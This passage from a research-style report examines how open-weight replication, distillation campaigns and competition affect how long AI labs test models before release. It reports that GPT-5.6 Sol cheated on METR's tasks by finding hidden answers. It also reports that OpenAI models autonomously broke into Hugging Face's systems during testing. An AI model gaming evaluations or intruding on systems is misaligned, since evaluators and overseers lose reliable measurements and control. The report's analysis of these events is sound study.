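A follower five months behind therefore puts about four-fifths as much pressure on the leader as a level rival would, even though it will probably lose. But Gan chose *κ* so that the labs in the model would put half their computing power into research, rather than estimating it from sales. The table also assumes that the follower can win the prize for itself, which is less likely for a developer that gives its model away.

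The size of the lag doesn't matter if followers take revenue in a different way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm with capability *A* earns exp(*αA* − *βB*) when its rival has capability *B*. Another advance therefore raises the leader's profit by the same percentage however far behind the follower is. The follower lowers the leader's profit without making another advance more attractive.

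Suppose the leader faces a constant risk of disaster whenever it is ahead of safety research, which progresses at a fraction *g* of the leader's top speed. If the follower never reacts to what the leader does, the leader races when the risk is below (1 − *g*)*α*, just as it would with no follower. If both firms are willing to hold back as long as the other does, they can keep to a safe pace when the risk is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these thresholds are 1 and 0.5. At a risk of 0.9, the leader would race against an open developer with a fixed schedule, but might tacitly agree with a responsive rival to go slowly.

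The effect of a distant follower depends on how customers respond when the gap changes. The follower gives the leader a reason to hurry if many customers would return to the leader for a slightly bigger advantage over the free model, but not if the free model takes about the same share of the leader's revenue either way. These theoretical models describe how fast a lab develops AI, so they apply to testing only to the extent that testing slows development.

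### More labs, and labs that publish everything

Most race models give more pessimistic results when open developers are counted as additional competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of the total into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects to be worse off if it succeeds. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

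A new entrant can also make the race safer if it is careful enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve the outcome, partly because private firms respond by slowing down. A safety-minded open developer might have the same effect, but one with weak safeguards would not.

Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard of catastrophe before a racing lab will accept the delay. The reduction must be 5.0 percentage points with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. If one rule bound all the labs, it would be 0.25. A lab with more rivals counts a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more competitors to take the prize from. Gan assumes here that the labs divide a fixed amount of danger between them. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, competitive pressure peaks at three labs and then falls, although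 the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

Gan also considers an idealized form of open source in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each takes full account of the danger its research adds, because that research moves everyone forward. The labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. This is almost the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues' result, where the leader is least safe when its lead is close to zero. The results differ because labs have no reason to compete for a small lead they can't keep.

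The ideal case is far from today's market, in which closed labs lead and separate open developers follow. Gan notes that part of the contest returns if labs delay publication or keep any research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, although Chinese developers make many of the leading open models.

### An experiment on being behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race by pairing 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it also raised the player's risk of a setback on winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round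 had a 20% chance of ending it.

Participants made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. In further analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. Those who were ahead tended to be more careful.

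These findings suggest that leading an open developer should make a lab more careful, but that an open developer that tests little might provoke the lab into testing less. The evidence is weak, because the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant only when they accounted for each player's first-round choice, and even then only barely. The participants also had only small payments at stake, so their choices are a poor guide to how a company with a legal department would act.

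### What the race models leave out

Most of these race models end with one winner, whereas labs release a new AI model every few months. A lab that comes second this time can come first next time, so losing one race should harm it less. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, that lowers *e* and lets the leader be safer. But the winner can spend its extra revenue on the next AI model, which makes each race more important than it would be by itself.

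In the same model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in reality a losing open model can do harm too. If that harm is equally likely whoever wins, it reduces every team's expected payoff by the same proportion, so the leader takes the same precautions (*s* = *Δ*/*e*) even though the world is more dangerous.

Many race models also assume that the competitors are alike, although a closed lab and an open developer differ greatly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, acknowledges that its race has two symmetric players who learn about safety at the same rate.

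In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety only slows a team down, but real customers will pay for some of it. Suppose their demand offsets a fraction *w* of the slowdown, so that a team's score is *c* − (1 − *w*)*s*. The follower then has to cut its safety by more to overtake, and the leader can maintain *s* = *Δ*/(*e*(1 − *w*)). With *e* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.5, a lead of 0.15 supports a safety level of 0.6, which would take a lead of 0.3 without customer demand. Customers who want a reliable model can therefore offset the pressure from a closer follower, but only for the kinds of testing whose results they notice.

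## When does easy copying make a lab wait longer?

A lab in a race hurries because it gains more by releasing first than second. Copying can reverse that if a release gives competitors the means to catch up. Each lab may then prefer to let another go first, which would turn the preemption game into a waiting game.

### From a race to a waiting game

Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, studied two firms that could each develop an innovation. The firm that does not develop it may still benefit by imitating it or buying a licence. Without imitation, a firm hurries partly because a rival's innovation would harm it. When imitation is easy, the rival's innovation benefits the firm instead, which removes that reason to hurry.

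Suppose two firms each earn 20 from their current products, and a new product costs 15 to develop. If nobody can copy it, the developer earns 50, or 35 after costs, while the other firm's earnings fall to 5, so both want to be first. If copying is easy and free, both firms earn 40, which leaves the developer with 25 after costs and the copier with 40. Each firm would still rather develop the product than have nobody do it, but it does best if the other firm pays for it.

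Katz and Shapiro found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. If this holds for AI, a leading lab should hesitate most over a large advance that others can easily copy.

Copying has a similar effect in the earlier example of two labs with equally good finished models. The lab that releases first, after *t* months, gets 60 − 5*t* − 100 · exp(−*t*/2), and the other gets 10. Now suppose someone copies the first model released and takes some of that lab's revenue, while the other lab still gets 10.

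| Value of going first, before delay and harm | Leader's best payoff | Kind of game | First release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 27 | Race | 1.8 months |
| 50 | 17 | Race | 2.6 months |
| 43 | 10 | Neither | 4.6 months |
| 40 | 7 | Waiting game | 5.7 months (median) |

At 50, the labs still race. At 43, a lab that releases on its own best date gets a payoff of 10, the same as its rival, so neither has a reason to hurry or wait. At 40, the leader's best payoff is about 7, so neither lab wants to release first, although both get nothing if neither ever releases.

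If the labs cannot agree on who goes first, each waits at least 4.6 months and then releases at an unpredictable time. The probability that a given lab is still holding out at month *t* is 3/(10 − *V*), where *V* is the payoff from releasing first at that time. There is a 50% chance that neither lab has released by 5.7 months. After about 7.5 months, the payoff from going first is negative, and there is a 9% chance that both labs reach that point and give up. Each lab expects a payoff of only 7, because the losses from waiting cancel out what it hoped to gain by coming second.

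If everyone knows that one lab will have to release first, perhaps because it needs the money, that lab releases at 4.6 months and the other follows.

Copying must therefore reduce the leader's 60 units by about 17 before the race stops. If the follower gains everything the leader loses, a loss of 8.5 is enough.

### How cheap copying has to be

Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, derive the condition from the cost of imitation. Two identical firms can enter a market whose size changes unpredictably. The innovator pays *I* to enter and the imitator pays *K*. Let *k* be the profit of a firm that has the market to itself, divided by the profit each firm earns when there are two. The firms neither race nor wait for each other when

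*K*/*I* = [(1 + *β*(*k* − 1)) / *k*^*β*]^(1/(*β* − 1)).

Firms play a waiting game if copying costs less than this threshold, and race if it costs more. The number *β*, which is always above 1, measures impatience. It is high when firms care little about distant profits, and low when the market is growing fast or is hard to predict, because waiting is then more valuable.

With *β* = 2, the critical ratio is 0.75 if a lone firm earns twice as much as each of two competitors, and 0.56 if it earns three times as much. If copying costs 60% as much as innovating, the firms therefore play a waiting game in the first market and race in the second. Cheap copying is necessary for a waiting game in this model but doesn't guarantee one. Even if copying costs a fifth as much as innovating, the firms race when a lone firm earns more than about 9.5 times as much as each of two competitors.

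Billette de Villemeur and colleagues used medicine to motivate their work. Many drugs are easy to copy once they are on sale, so drug makers rely on patents. Vaccines are harder to copy because the finished product does not reveal important details of how it was made. A closed AI model is partly like each. Customers cannot see how the lab trained it, but they can collect its answers and train another model on them.

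In the model, an innovator pays the development cost when it enters the market, so it can save money by letting a rival go first. This part of the model fits AI badly, because a lab that has finished training an AI system has already paid for the training and can't get that money back by waiting. The saving matters more when a lab is deciding whether to begin an expensive training run.

Two labs with equally good finished models also have little to learn from copying each other. An open developer is more likely to copy, but its free model would compete with both labs. If this reduces the gains from releasing first and releasing second by the same amount, the labs have as much reason to race as before. Each lab would wait for the other to release first only if copying did less harm to the lab that released second, perhaps because its customers are locked in or its model is different enough.

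A lab that is alone at the frontier has no rival to race. It can test for longer without shortening its lead over a pure copier, as in the single-lab calculation, but nobody else will release first if it waits. An independent open developer, by contrast, can either pay for its own research or wait for a closed lab to release something worth copying.

### What a copier gets from a release

A release lets copiers train their own models on the released model's outputs, which is called distillation. The most useful outputs are often reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes while working out an answer. Copiers can also use the released model to help develop their own in other ways. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which supplies the rewards for training another model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026),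 Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and to research model designs.

A release also proves that a result is possible, which helps competitors decide where to spend their research money. An announcement can do that without giving anyone access to the model. If the lab publishes its methods, competitors can use those too, but publishing them is a separate decision from releasing the model.

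The copier does not get the original model's weights, training data or computing power, so it still needs a good base model and many chips of its own. The student model gains abilities from the teacher model but not its safeguards. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation could help a student model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges collected from the teacher contained little about those subjects.

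### The campaigns that labs have reported

OpenAI's complaints go back to early 2025. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to train R1. Anthropic has the best figures. Of the 16 million exchanges it reported in February 2026, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Its September report gives much larger numbers.

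| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Part of the increase since February may come from better detection. Also, not every exchange counted became a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept a portion for training. Anthropic attributes the campaigns with high confidence, but outsiders cannot inspect the account records it relied on.

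OpenAI made a similar disclosure the same month in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts, beginning in the first week of July, to extract reasoning that the company withholds from users. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but offered no hard evidence for the link, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

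### How much copying explains

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make the strongest claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese AI companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns, which is weak evidence because a company can collect a lot of data this way and still make most of its progress through other work. Some of the advisory's details are also puzzling. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out about seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

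Anthropic's own claims are more moderate. In February it said that the Chinese developers' advances depended "in significant part" on extracted capabilities. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, also credits the developers' talent and their success in getting around American controls on chip exports. In July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that distillation could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, and each of these explanations supports that policy. Fortune (2026) also describes a dispute about where standard industry practice begins.

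Anthropic never made Mythos Preview available to the public, and it says it has seen no attempts to distil that model or its successor, Mythos 5. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about five months after Mythos Preview could. Zhipu must have relied on its own research or learned from other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to the best model of another American lab. It used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Withholding a model protects its outputs from being copied, but it does much less to delay an open equivalent if a rival is selling a model that is nearly as good.

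Better defences should soon test whether open developers depend mainly on distillation. If they do, the replication lag should grow as labs cut off their supply. The early evidence is inconclusive. Moonshot matched Fable 5.1 in 64 days despite that model's new protections against copying, but Moonshot may have used older data or other labs' models. By early December, the best open model was 93 days behind, which is within the usual range.

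Even if copying encourages a lab to wait longer before any one release, it may also push the lab to move faster over a series of releases. A developer that catches up by distilling this year's model can use the distilled model to do better research for next year's, and so become a stronger independent rival. *2028* similarly argues that firms are likely to release faster and take less care before deployment if Chinese labs are close behind. The waiting-game models leave out this effect on later releases because they end after one innovation.

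### Defences that take the place of waiting

A lab that fears copying can release its model and protect the outputs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Anthropic also limits what new accounts can do with Claude's earlier reasoning and charges for blocked requests.

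Hiding a model's full reasoning seems to make copying it considerably less effective. In an Anthropic experiment, a student model trained on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, while a student trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point difference measures the effect of withholding the full reasoning, not the total benefit of distillation. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI got a similar result with programming and defensive security work. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

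These defences have drawbacks. Anthropic says it turned away meaningful revenue, because distillers pay for what they use and their traffic ran to trillions of tokens. Those payments also offset some of the sales a lab loses to copying. O'Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning, because it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Hiding it from copiers can make a released model harder for its users to supervise.

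Defences against copying can also shorten testing. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues show that when an innovator can make its product harder to copy, going first becomes more valuable and a race becomes more likely. In the two-lab example, if better protection halves the leader's loss from copying, from 20 units to 10, the labs stop waiting for each other and start racing. The median time to the first release then falls from 5.7 months to 2.6.

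### How to recognise a lab that is waiting

A lab that delays release because of copying can be expected to restrict the access that copiers need. It might sell the model only to vetted customers, hide the reasoning, or put the model in its own apps before opening the interface that lets other companies' software send requests in bulk. Apps offer limited protection because, according to the American agencies, copiers also buy premium subscriptions and share them among developers. A long period of internal use would also be consistent with a delay because of copying.

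Each of these signs can have another cause. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models because of what people could do with them in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says Astra needs stronger safeguards before release because of its hacking ability. A lab may keep a model internal for a long time only because it lacks the computing power to serve the public. Hidden reasoning is particularly ambiguous because it shows that a lab takes copying seriously but also lets the lab release sooner.

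There would be stronger evidence that copying made a lab wait if the lab had finished its tests and safeguards and had the capacity to sell the model, but held it back until soon after a rival launched an equal one. Copiers could then learn from the rival's model anyway, so withholding would achieve little. Unfinished tests at launch are evidence against this kind of waiting. AISI's incomplete tests of Astra, for instance, are easier to explain if OpenAI was in a hurry than if it was waiting for a rival to launch first.

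A lab that waits may not use the time for testing. It can use the model for its own research, prepare a sales campaign or move its testers to the next model. In the two-lab example, a lab that tests for all 5.7 months leaves about 6 units of expected harm. If it stops testing after 1.8 months but still waits until 5.7 months to release the model, it leaves 41, the same as in the race.

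## How long do labs test, and has the time become shorter?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some people who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 had six months, and that some of those testing o3 two years later had less than a week. These figures are the best-known evidence that labs now test for less time. But they describe a few people's access at one company, and the dates that outside evaluators have published show a less regular pattern.

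### The Financial Times report

The newspaper spoke to eight people who had tested OpenAI's models as employees or outsiders. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarizes the finding: testing time fell from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) adds that GPT-4's testers found worrying capabilities only after two months. Testers given a week would probably have missed them, unless better tools made up for the lost time. Testers also complained that they had too few resources and that OpenAI evaluated less advanced versions of its models than the ones it released.

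Accounts of the report disagree about which competitors OpenAI was trying to keep up with. TechBriefly points to open-weight rivals such as DeepSeek. But according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper's sources named Meta, Google and xAI, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* lists the same three companies. Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models, so even this list does not separate open-weight competition from other competition. The report is decent evidence that competition shortened some tests, but weak evidence that open replication did.

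Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI first applied the new version to o3 and the smaller o4-mini. In their system card, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A short test may be enough to show that a model is far below a threshold, but it is less reassuring when the model is close to one, because a tester with more time might have found stronger capabilities.

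GPT-4 may also be a poor baseline. OpenAI finished pre-training it about seven months before release, at a time when labs released major models less often. If a lab now finished a model every three months and tested each one for six months, then by the time it released each model, it would have finished training two newer ones.

### Dates from outside evaluators

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the longest series of evaluation reports available for comparison, with 15 from March 2023 to September 2026. OpenAI or Anthropic cooperated on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement, so the list can't be used to compare how long open developers and closed labs test.

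METR's access to models has often been short, but it has not become steadily shorter. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities. In February 2025 it received an earlier snapshot of GPT-4.5 a week before release. METR later described its time testing o3 as relatively short, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, though OpenAI denied compromising safety. That summer METR got better information about GPT-5, though not necessarily more time to test it. OpenAI answered a checklist about how it had trained the model, and an AI monitor reviewed the model's reasoning for METR, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). In November METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model.

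The 2026 evaluations are harder to compare. METR (2026) lists everything OpenAI supplied for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how long METR had access. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) dates its observations to September 23, 47 days before Anthropic published the model's system card.

In the table, a dash marks a gap in the comparison and does not mean that access was short.

| Model | Tester | Time | Version tested | Stated limits |
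|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Financial Times sources | Six months for some | — | Some worrying capabilities emerged only after two months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | About ten days | — | No confident upper limit on capabilities |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | Access one week before release | Earlier snapshot | — |
| o3 (April 2025) | Financial Times sources | Under a week for some | — | Too little time and too few resources |
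| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | — | — | — |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | Early and final snapshots | Late warning of a bug; unverified assurances from OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | — | Final snapshot and a "railfree" version | No robust measurement, because the model cheated |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | AISI | — | — | Limited time; unfinished tests of the model as an agent |
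| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | METR | Observations 47 days before the system card | Early snapshot | — |

The time outside testers had with OpenAI's models fell most between GPT-4 and the models of 2024 and 2025. METR's known testing times then went from about ten days to one week and later rose to two weeks, so they don't show a continuing decline. The timing also counts against blaming DeepSeek, because METR had only ten days with o1-preview four months before DeepSeek released R1. However, Meta's Llama 3.1 had already come within 71 days of the frontier in the summer of 2024.

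The table has too few entries to show such a trend for other labs, with one for Anthropic and none for Google, Meta or xAI. Most entries also concern one evaluator, and access may have changed differently for AISI, CAISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and other misaligned behaviour. Outside evaluators' dates also don't show how long a lab's own staff spent testing.

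### What a count of days leaves out

METR had about two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counting from the first snapshot, but about one week counting from a later warning about a bug. It received an early snapshot on November 4 and a second on November 7, and OpenAI declared the second one final on November 11. On November 12, METR learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. Apart from some work on the early snapshot, METR collected all its published results after that warning. It sent OpenAI a draft on November 14 and published its report on November 19.

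METR therefore had 15 days between first access and publication, 12 days with the final snapshot, and two days between the bug warning and its draft. Any rule about testing time would face the same ambiguity. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) notes that a minimum period could start from the first snapshot, the final one, or any snapshot similar enough to the model the lab ends up using.

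How much an evaluator learns in a day also depends on how fast it can run the model. METR checked 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating and allowed up to 32 million tokens for each, or 12.3 billion in total. If METR could process a million tokens a minute (an invented figure), those runs would take up to 8.6 days. At ten million a minute, they would take less than one. METR also found that the model gained little from using more than 5 million tokens per attempt. With that cap, the runs would take up to 1.3 days at the slower speed. A lab can therefore shorten a test without weakening it by letting the evaluator use more tokens per minute. If the lab sets that limit too low, two weeks of access can be nearly useless.

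Evaluators can also build on earlier tests. METR had concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to let AI take over most AI research or survive on its own outside human control, so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it mainly had to check that the improvement was small. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. It then extended the trend to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, still below the level it considered dangerous. Two weeks of work therefore covered roughly six months of future models, provided that progress did not suddenly speed up.

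Anthropic reasoned similarly in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, relying partly on its earlier assessment that Fable 5, a more capable model, posed very low alignment risk. This saves work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over, and a less capable model can still behave worse.

Testing often continues after the first users get access. OpenAI first gave deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to its Pro subscribers, and did more human and automated testing before releasing it more widely. At the US government's request, OpenAI began the release of GPT-5.6 with a preview for a few trusted partners, and it kept testing during the preview. The commentary *GPT-5.6* quotes OpenAI describing its safeguard testing as already more intensive than for any earlier release.

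GPT-5.6 also has no single release date. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company introduced updated versions in ChatGPT on August 6 but kept the July versions in its coding tool. The measured testing time therefore depends on whether the endpoint is the June preview, the July versions or the August update.

Outside review can come even later. METR's review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work is dated March 12, 2026, a month after the report. METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy, which an evaluator rushing to meet a launch date might not have had time to use properly.

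### When the same time produces less knowledge

A test can become less informative even if the evaluator has the same amount of time to run it. METR normally counts a task as failed if the model cheats, for example by finding the hidden answers. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting those attempts as successes raised the estimated task length from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 1.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later, counting them as successes raised it from 11.3 hours to more than 270, a factor of over 20.

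Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

Another week with the same tasks would probably not have helped much. METR needed longer tasks and test environments that are harder to exploit. These take time to build, but they can be built before a particular model is available. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

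Some faults do require longer tests. annawang's examples are problems that arise when many AI agents work together, when a task takes a long time, or when a model remembers earlier work. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for five days, an evaluator with a week can find it by running many copies at once. But that leaves the lab no time to attempt a repair and repeat the five-day test.

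### Why evaluators are struggling

In July 2026 evaluators were again complaining that some of them got days instead of weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Axios links this to competition among American labs, but does not name the labs that shortened access or give dates for particular models. The published access times for 2026 are too incomplete to check the claim.

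Axios also describes several difficulties that have little to do with competition. Evaluators often share one connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limit. Larger tests need more computing power, which has become expensive. Many models also score so highly on routine hacking tests that the results no longer distinguish between them.

Harder tests can be expensive to make. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said that details of one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the company would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had tested a model, and an extra month would not reduce that cost.

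Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all stem from evaluators' need to stay on good terms with labs, which give them access voluntarily. If Chan is right, even a lab with no competitors might offer an evaluator only a few days, because it gains little from offering more. Short outside access would then be weak evidence of competitive pressure.

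Testing longer before release also does not reduce some risks, because a model can cause harm before it is released. The week before the Axios report, OpenAI's models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators want outsiders to start testing during training. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had argued that employees could misuse an unreleased model and thieves could steal its weights.

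METR has since done longer assessments that do not depend on a release date. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models during a four-week assessment. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff worked at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks.

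According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted from public view a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, METR spent more time examining Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026 than the number of days before each launch suggests.

### Internal use before release

Employees may use a model for months before the public can. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and still had not released it publicly four months later. Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back, while the US government delayed Fable through export controls and restricted the release of GPT-5.6 that year. Little of the delay in these cases was due to lengthy testing.

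Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart from METR's study of Anthropic to estimate the usual gap between the best model that most Anthropic employees could use and the best one available to the public. It compares the two models for each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model led by about 5 points on average on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 5.4 points after allowing for a period when Fable was unavailable.

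Brinton's figure measures capability, so converting it to time requires an assumption. Earlier in 2026, open models' four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on Epoch's index. If scores on Anthropic's version rise at the same rate, 5 points is about two and a half months. The two scales may differ, and if scores rise more slowly on Anthropic's, the gap would be longer.

Part of this gap seems to come from Anthropic's employees using a newer model while the company prepared the previous one for release, so the gap also doesn't measure how long a single model waits. By late September, employees were using what METR's chart calls Model 4. The snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested appears in the same study as "Model 3 Early", and Anthropic did not publish the system card for Mythos 5.2 until November.

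Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists the work besides testing that goes into a release, such as filters, interfaces, arrangements with cloud companies, legal work and extra training for tasks like making slides. Patel expects labs to postpone this work for longer as AI becomes more useful for their own research, because it takes effort away from building the next model. Even if the delay stays the same, the capability gap between internal and released models may grow. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, so a three-month internal lead now represents about as much progress as a six-month lead did.

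Safety concerns can also lengthen the interval. In September, Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some of their employees now fear that unreleased models are too unsafe to release.

If the prospect of open replication were forcing labs to release finished models quickly, the period of internal use should be getting shorter. There is no sign of that in Anthropic's 2026 record, although the government's interventions make it hard to know what the company would have done otherwise. If a lab's employees have a model for months and outside testers get only a few days, the lab has chosen to involve the testers late. A lab can involve them earlier, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2,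 where METR had recorded its observations almost seven weeks before the system card came out.

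## Have open rivals changed release dates?

The four best-known cases in which an open rival might have changed a release date all involve OpenAI. The company kept to its schedule for the language model GPT-2, may have opened the image generator DALL-E 2 to everyone a little sooner, and promised earlier releases after DeepSeek released R1. The only release date that clearly changed was that of its own open model, gpt-oss, which OpenAI postponed. For comparison, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before the annual conference of Google, a closed rival.

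### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it feared that people would use the largest of the model's four versions to write fake news or impersonate others in email. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed. OpenAI published the weights of the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, and those of two larger versions in May and August. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied how convincing GPT-2's text was, how to detect it and how extremists might use it.

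In August OpenAI planned to publish the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or misuse of the smaller models changed its mind. It had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published a copy of the largest version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and notes that the students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code of a similar model, GROVER, and used a text encoder that OpenAI had published with its small versions. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had built another copy but decided against publishing it after talking to researchers.

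OpenAI published its largest version on November 5, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The earlier steps had taken about three months each and this one took two to three, so the students' copy made little or no difference to the pace. OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan, even though others had released larger models since August, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

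Replication weakened the case for withholding the full GPT-2 model indefinitely. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and published smaller versions, so motivated people could reproduce the rest. But OpenAI also had other evidence that favoured release. Readers rated the credibility of text from the full model at 6.91 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.72 for the largest version already available, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

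GPT-2's release is weak evidence about commercial pressure, because OpenAI wasn't selling the model and lost no revenue by waiting. It is a better test of the discounted-harm argument, in which a lab ignores harm that people could do anyway with an open equivalent. By that reasoning, OpenAI could have published its largest version as soon as the students published theirs, but it waited more than two months.

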